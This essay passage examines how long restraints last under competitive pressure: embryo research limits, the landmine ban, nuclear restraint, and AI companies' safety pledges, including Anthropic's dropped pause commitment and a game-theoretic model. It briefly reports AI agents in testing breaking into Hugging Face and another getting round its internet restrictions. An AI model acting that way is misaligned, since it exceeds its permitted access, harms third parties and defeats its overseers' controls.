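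In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow voluntarily, relaxed its recommendation that scientists observe the limit, according to the Progress Educational Trust. HDBI's *Public dialogue on early human embryo research* notes that the society wanted meaningful public discussion before any change to the regulations.

In Britain the HFEA consulted on changes to the 1990 Act in 2023, and in 2024 it recommended extending the limit from 14 to 28 days. BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* lists the expected benefits, including a better understanding of genetic conditions and miscarriage. The regulator's chief executive, Peter Thompson, acknowledged in a speech that some people oppose all embryo research and others want scientists to learn more from the first 14 days before going further, but the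 regulator decided that the case for extension was stronger on balance. Danielle Hamm, director of the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent advisory body, also raised competition, warning that Britain risked "falling behind", according to BioNews' *NCOB director calls for modernisation of embryo and fertility research regulations*.

Everyone can count to 28 too, so Warnock's argument would also allow a later limit that is no harder to enforce. Supporters of an extension have also looked for a visible marker to replace the primitive streak. Briefly's *Human embryo research* mentions the closing of the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord. But if Parliament moves the limit soon after scientists can reach it, people will have less reason to believe that the next limit will hold. Schelling's doubts about commitments to a number apply here.

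As of December 2026 the law had not changed. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics is reviewing the rule, and its *Reviewing the 14-day rule project FAQs* gave summer 2026 as the expected publication date for the full findings. In December its *Public dialogue* was still inviting people to consider several options for the limit. Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026) reports that on 10 November the Dutch Senate voted by 38 to 35 to let scientists create embryos purely for research, where previously they could use only those left over from fertility treatment. They still may not keep an embryo for more than 14 days or implant it in a womb.

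Scientists can now also build structures from stem cells that resemble early embryos, which Parliament did not have in mind when it passed the 1990 Act. If these models become accurate enough, researchers may learn how embryos develop after the 14th day without breaking the limit. The rule would then drift, in Mahoney and Thelen's sense.

### How long each restraint lasted once it hurt

A rule's age can be misleading if for years nobody had much to gain by breaking it, so it is fairer to count from when breaking it first offered a real gain. By that measure nuclear restraint is the oldest of the four, because the United States already had something to gain from using the bomb in Korea in 1950. The limit on British embryo research has constrained researchers since 2016, and it still stands. Five countries gave up the landmine ban within four years of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.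 The NIH began to relax its gene-splicing rules two and a half years after issuing them.

This order gives some support to the first position. Many people think it wrong in itself to use a nuclear weapon or to treat a human embryo as mere material, and those two restraints have lasted longest under pressure. Few people thought splicing genes in bacteria was wrong in itself if it was safe, and those rules loosened fastest. But the NIH relaxed them because evidence had removed the reason for them, not because people lacked conviction. The landmine ban had as strong a moral defence as the embryo limit, yet it gave way in the countries that felt most threatened. Most countries far from any likely war have stayed in the convention, perhaps more because they are safe than because of their principles.

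The embryo limit is a closer comparison, since scientists and Parliament faced the same rule, the same reasons for it and the same new techniques. A society of researchers only had to revise a document to change its guideline, and did so within five years. Changing the British law takes a vote in Parliament, where opponents of all embryo research also have a say, and the law has not changed in ten years. That favours the second position, although the two bodies also want different things, since many of the society's members would like to do the experiments.

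This kind of comparison isn't possible for nuclear weapons. Every government that has them has reason to fear both retaliation and setting a precedent for their use, so nobody can observe a nuclear power restrained only by moral objections.

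## Do AI developers' safety pledges hold under competition?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence risk no retaliation when they give up a restraint, and several have already done so. Their pledges date from 2018 or later, and most of the people who made them still run the companies, so none is evidence that a rule can outlast its makers. But the companies published the wording of each pledge and each change, and they faced competition throughout. The pledges are therefore fairly good evidence of what happens when a young rule first becomes a competitive disadvantage.

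### Two promises from 2018

In 2018 Google was helping the US Defense Department analyse drone footage under Project Maven. After thousands of employees signed a letter of protest, Google decided not to renew the contract. On 7 June its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published *AI at Google: our principles*, which listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people".

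In October 2018 Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it couldn't be sure the work would fit its AI principles. It also lacked some of the security certifications the contract required, so the principles may not have been decisive. In December 2022 Google and three rivals won places on a successor contract worth up to $9 billion.

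On 4 February 2025 Google removed its pledge not to pursue certain uses of AI, including weapons. Two senior executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, explained the new principles in *Responsible AI: Our 2024 report and ongoing work*, citing "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and arguing that democracies should lead it. The pledge had lasted six years and eight months, and Sundar Pichai was chief executive both when Google made it and when Google removed it. In 2018 he had promised to adapt the company's approach as it learned, but Manyika and Hassabis cited competition, not anything Google had learned about whether AI weapons do harm. Employees had won the pledge by protesting, and no contract, trustee or law enforced it.

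OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, when a nonprofit still ran the whole organisation. The Charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's leaders feared that a race in the late stages of building AGI would leave no time for precautions. They promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. The promise would typically apply once the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

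A company that kept this promise would give up its business just when the business was worth most. The promise is also easy to avoid, because OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values, takes enough care and is close enough to succeeding, and the Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. People who expect to win a race will tend to find that every rival fails one of these conditions. OpenAI has not publicly invoked the clause.

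OpenAI has changed its legal form twice. In 2019 it set up a for-profit company with a cap on investors' returns. In October 2025 it removed the cap and turned that company into a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, took about 26% of the shares and kept the power to appoint the directors. Delaware's attorney general reviewed the change and secured a commitment that the directors would consider only OpenAI's mission on safety and security questions. The Charter stayed on OpenAI's website through the reorganisation, but a rival would have a hard time enforcing it.

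### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees, made the most detailed pledge of the three. Its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. An ASL-3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon, or would show early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help.

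Each level required stronger protection against misuse and theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run it. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outstripped its ability to meet these requirements. It also promised to define each level's tests before training models at the level below.

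The policy included a formal procedure for changing the rules, which required the board's approval. It also had a narrow escape clause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's assessment for the research organisation GovAI, traces how that clause widened. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to press the US government to act.

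Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the version with the broader clause, still opens by calling itself "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Someone who read only the summary would have thought the promise firm, because its dependence on competitors appeared in a footnote. The condition also made a poor escape clause because outsiders can't easily see what safeguards a rival has on an unreleased model, whereas they could see that Britain was at war in 1797. OpenAI added a similar condition to its own safety framework in April 2025.

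The rule worked at ASL-3. In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer show that its newest model fell below the threshold, so it applied the stricter safeguards without proof that the danger was real. Holden Karnofsky, who advised on the policy and later led its revision, believes that the company would not otherwise have made its models so hard to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. The work needed staff from many departments with other priorities, and the policy made it clear to all of them that the work was required. But Anthropic (2026) describes the burden on its operations as reasonable, so this was only a moderate test of the rule.

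### Why Anthropic dropped the commitment

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. It separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The demanding safeguards for future models moved to the second category, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

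The company's main reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic gave three further reasons in its announcement:

- The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which ruled out a strong case that they were safe without showing that they were dangerous. Longer laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished.
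- The US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth, so a company that paused could not expect regulators to make its rivals follow.
- Some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company. The research organisation RAND has judged that security against the most capable states' top-priority operations is "currently not possible".

In 2023 Anthropic considered and rejected part of this argument. It explained in a footnote that it would measure a model's danger without counting the effects of other companies' models, to avoid a race to the bottom. It wrote that just because rivals' models posed a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". By 2026 its position was that "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole". The footnote covered only how to measure risk, so the two statements don't strictly contradict each other, but they imply opposite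 courses for a company in a race.

Whether a lone pause does harm depends on how rivals would respond if the company kept racing. Suppose, with invented figures, that three companies are equally likely to build the first very powerful model. The model has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe if the careful company builds it, and a 10% chance if either rival does. The overall risk is (2 + 10 + 10)/3, or about 7.3%. If the careful company pauses, a rival will build the model and the risk rises to 10%, which supports Anthropic's argument. But a careful company that stays in the race may also make the others hurry. If its presence raises each rival's risk to 14%, the overall risk is (2 + 14 + 14)/3, or 10%, the same as if it had paused. If it raises their risk further, pausing is safer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that being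 ahead "also accelerates the field", but nobody has measured by how much.

Anthropic gave up the commitment before it applied, writing that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen" but looked likely. The Baltic states similarly left the landmine treaty before any invasion. However, the treaty would have prevented them from leaving once a war began, whereas Anthropic could have revised its policy at any time. Unlike the owner of Ben & Jerry's, Anthropic also did not have to get around an independent board.

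The revision kept every safeguard already in force and added some duties. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals. It calls these public goals and "not hard commitments". It also promises a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguards if the cost is comparable. The changes have come faster since. Version 3.0 was the fourth revision in 29 months, and Anthropic had reached version 3.4 by 8 July, less than five months later. Some of these changes were small, such as those in April, when Anthropic clarified two passages and replaced roadmap goals it had already met.

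### Sacred cows

Karnofsky defended frequent revision before he joined Anthropic. His *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024) compares AI companies' safety commitments to a "minimum viable product", an early version that a firm releases to find its faults. He argues that decades of research might produce better rules, but too late. He suggests that critics pay less attention to a framework's lack of rigour and more to how often its owner revises it. The erosion argument implies that frequent revision is a risk, since each revision is another chance for a costly rule to be weakened or dropped.

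When version 3.0 came out, he said that he had pushed for the change for about a year and was frustrated to see people treat the old policy as a "sacred cow". He wants critics to judge a revision on its merits, without presuming that any loosening is dishonourable. By his account, employees worked hard towards ASL-3 because they could reach it. The next level seemed to require protecting the model weights from state-backed attackers, perhaps within two years, and he saw no way to do that without a long pause, possibly of years. Staff lost their sense of urgency because that goal was out of reach.

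He also thinks the old rule put pressure on people's judgement. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed the next threshold, it would have to stop or slow down, so everyone had a reason to conclude that the model hadn't crossed it. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls, but says he felt the pressure. This is a serious objection to any rule that depends on the people it restrains to decide when it applies. One remedy is to remove the requirement to stop or slow down, as Anthropic did. Another is to give the decision to an office with no schedule to meet, as the Navy did in its submarine programme.

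Karnofsky's case doesn't fit the third position neatly. Nobody at Anthropic claims that powerful models, the reason for the pause, are no longer dangerous. To critics, the policy looks like the newspaper's advertising rule, still well founded but now too expensive. Karnofsky thinks the design was mistaken from the start, because a company stopping alone was never a good way to reduce the danger. He has said he would have proposed something far less ambitious if he had foreseen how hard the policy would be to revise.

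The critics' strongest complaint is that people were led to believe the commitment was binding, because Anthropic's own employees had called it that. One employee, Evan Hubinger, published an essay in October 2023 titled *RSPs are pauses done right*. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* (2024) reported that the company had "voluntarily constrained itself". Karnofsky accepts that people easily got the impression of an unconditional promise and that Anthropic is responsible for it, but he points out that the text always allowed for revision.

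The complaint matters because Anthropic gained from its reputation. Amodei writes that many of the thousands of candidates it recruited joined because it was known for some responsible practice. Such a company resembles the employer in the toxin puzzle, who has already had years of cheap labour when the time comes to keep the promise. Candidates who believed the pledge was firm have less reason to rely on the next one, even if every argument for dropping the first was sound.

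Williams and Freund first viewed version 3.0 negatively but came to see it more favourably. They think dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will weaken their own frameworks without copying the new reports. They also note that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress. But they already doubted that it would ever pause, and they prefer an honest admission to a commitment that nobody would keep. Their doubt is some evidence that the original pledge was a weak commitment device. They suggest modest promises that Anthropic could still make alone, such as minimum spending on safety or requiring the board's approval before it releases a highly capable model.

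### Six weeks in November

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company had gone public on 19 November, raising $81 billion. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said that no particular incident had prompted the decision and that the company would extend the delay if its safety work was unsatisfactory in January.

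Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had also held back the general release of new models until its filters against misuse improved, and had limited its own employees' use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety work and was moving more than 100 others.

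Nine months after Anthropic dropped its duty to pause, it paused for six weeks. This supports Karnofsky's view that a careful company doesn't need a rigid rule to hold back. Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so the delay was not trivial. If the gap is three months, six weeks is nearly half of it.

But the company's shares rose about 7% at the opening and closed up 15.9%, at $106.45. If investors were responding to the delay, it cost shareholders nothing that day, so the episode is a weak test of whether companies keep costly rules.

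The share price may not measure the cost of the delay. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in breaking encryption, and investors may have been buying because of them, though the company had not confirmed them. The shares had also traded for less than two weeks, and the prices of newly listed shares often swing widely. The real cost of waiting would appear later, if customers moved to a rival with a newer model. A company with $81 billion in new money can also afford a six-week delay more easily than most.

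Anthropic's leaders have held back at greater cost before. In the summer of 2022 they finished training the first Claude and decided not to release it, partly to avoid setting off a race. No policy had required them to hold it back. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT. TIME judged that the decision had probably cost Anthropic, then a start-up of about 50 people, billions of dollars. Amodei told the magazine he suspected the decision was right, but that it was "not totally clear-cut". He made it without knowing that ChatGPT was coming, and it is unclear whether he would have done the same had he known the cost.

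These cases show that leaders can choose restraint without a rule, but a rule is for the occasions when they would rather not hold back. Under the 2023 policy, a test result would have required a pause for as long as compliance took. In November, Amodei chose the date and the minimum length, and in January he will judge whether progress is good enough. He writes that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this or how he would find out he was wrong.

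OpenAI held back in 2026 too, but after accidents. In July, agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. After another agent got round its internet restrictions in September, OpenAI stopped more of its work on its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India, and Reuters reported that it had shelved a release planned for October. Few organisations need a rule to make them careful in the weeks after an accident, but that care can fade, as it did when the Navy's standards slipped about twenty years after the Thresher sank.

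Developers have already had difficulty keeping newer promises. In September Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI followed. Anthropic has since brought in three organisations, including METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. But thezvi writes that developers have not given evaluators everything an employee would see, because the companies also have intellectual property to protect.

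Amodei's essay calls for legislation, including "speed limits" on the use of AI to build better AI. He favours a law that would block developers from training or releasing models above certain thresholds without matching safeguards. This is close to the pledge his company dropped in February, except that the government would enforce it and it would apply to every American competitor. He still considers a complete halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

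### Sixteen companies and their promises to the White House

The best-known companies may not be typical. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that signed a set of eight commitments in 2023 and 2024. Their promises included having experts try to make their models misbehave, protecting model weights and rewarding outsiders who reported flaws. The White House did not set penalties or arrange monitoring.

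The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, taken word for word from the text, and searched what each company had published up to the end of 2024. Two of them independently scored all 480 combinations of company and item. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, and Apple scored lowest at 13.3%.

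Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as both 17% and 22.9%, but only 17% fits its other results. Three companies met two of the three items and two met one, for a total of 8 out of a possible 48. The next weakest commitment was rewarding outside reports of flaws, at 34.4%, with eight companies at zero. No company met the item on helping citizens understand the technology.

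A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence that the company had acted. The companies had mostly not promised to publish what they did, and a firm may have good reason to keep its security arrangements secret. Some promises, such as "empowering trust and safety teams", were also too vague to score firmly. High scores can also be misleading. The commitment to label AI-generated sound and images averaged 92.2%, largely because companies that made no such models passed automatically.

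The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, averaged 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. If competition alone made companies break their promises, the ones competing hardest should have scored worst. However, the leaders may have had more staff to write documents, and the commitments suited them better, since some of the other companies hardly develop models. The study measured each company only once, so it can't show whether any company was keeping its promises better or worse than a year earlier.

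### A model of constrained AI under competition

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition would favour AI systems without firm moral constraints, because they can behave well when that is advantageous and badly when it isn't. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026), a theoretical paper, reaches a similar result for a different reason. Its constrained AI is useful to the people who choose it, and that usefulness eventually destroys the demand for it.

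Pairs of strangers play a game in which each can cooperate or cheat. Each earns R if both cooperate and P if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat earns T and the other earns S, where T > R > P > S. A share x of the population are conditional cooperators, who get extra satisfaction b from mutual cooperation and so prefer to cooperate if the other person will. The rest are selfish. Players can't tell which kind of person they face.

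Each player picks an AI to act for him. A "moral" AI can only cooperate, while an unconstrained one can do either, and both players see which kind the other has chosen. A cooperator who picks the moral AI therefore reassures other cooperators, as the feelings in Frank's theory do. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and b = 3, the figures Ao and Wu use for illustration, cooperators with no AI would need to make up at least half the population before they dared to cooperate. With moral AI, some of them cooperate as soon as their share exceeds

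(P − S)/(R + b − S) = 1/6.

But selfish players can also see the moral AI, and they cheat its users. If 40% of people are cooperators, 70% of them choose the moral AI, or 28% of the population. Cooperators then earn an average material payoff of 1.31, and selfish players earn 2.12. Ao and Wu assume that the type of person who earns more becomes more common, so the share of cooperators falls, and demand for the moral AI falls with it. Once cooperators make up only one-sixth of the population, nobody chooses the moral AI.

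Small imperfections don't solve the problem. If players can't always see which AI the other has chosen, people abandon the moral AI sooner, which leaves more cooperators in the population. If the moral AI's constraint occasionally fails and lets its user cheat, that AI stays attractive for longer and the number of cooperators falls further.

The result can change when players may refuse to deal with one another. In one stable outcome, everyone, including selfish people, chooses the moral AI and turns away anyone who doesn't. Selfish people and cooperators then earn the same, so cooperators no longer lose ground. But selfish people still do better in other possible outcomes, and the model doesn't predict which outcome a population will reach.

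Ao and Wu model people who choose an AI to act for them, not companies that promise to pause, so their result applies to safety pledges only by analogy. The players also meet only once, so the model leaves out the reputation a real company might want to protect. The right to refuse resembles the market pressure Amodei expects. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in that practice. In Ao and Wu's model, such pressure works fully only if everybody refuses, but many customers and job applicants will deal with whichever company has the best AI or pays most.
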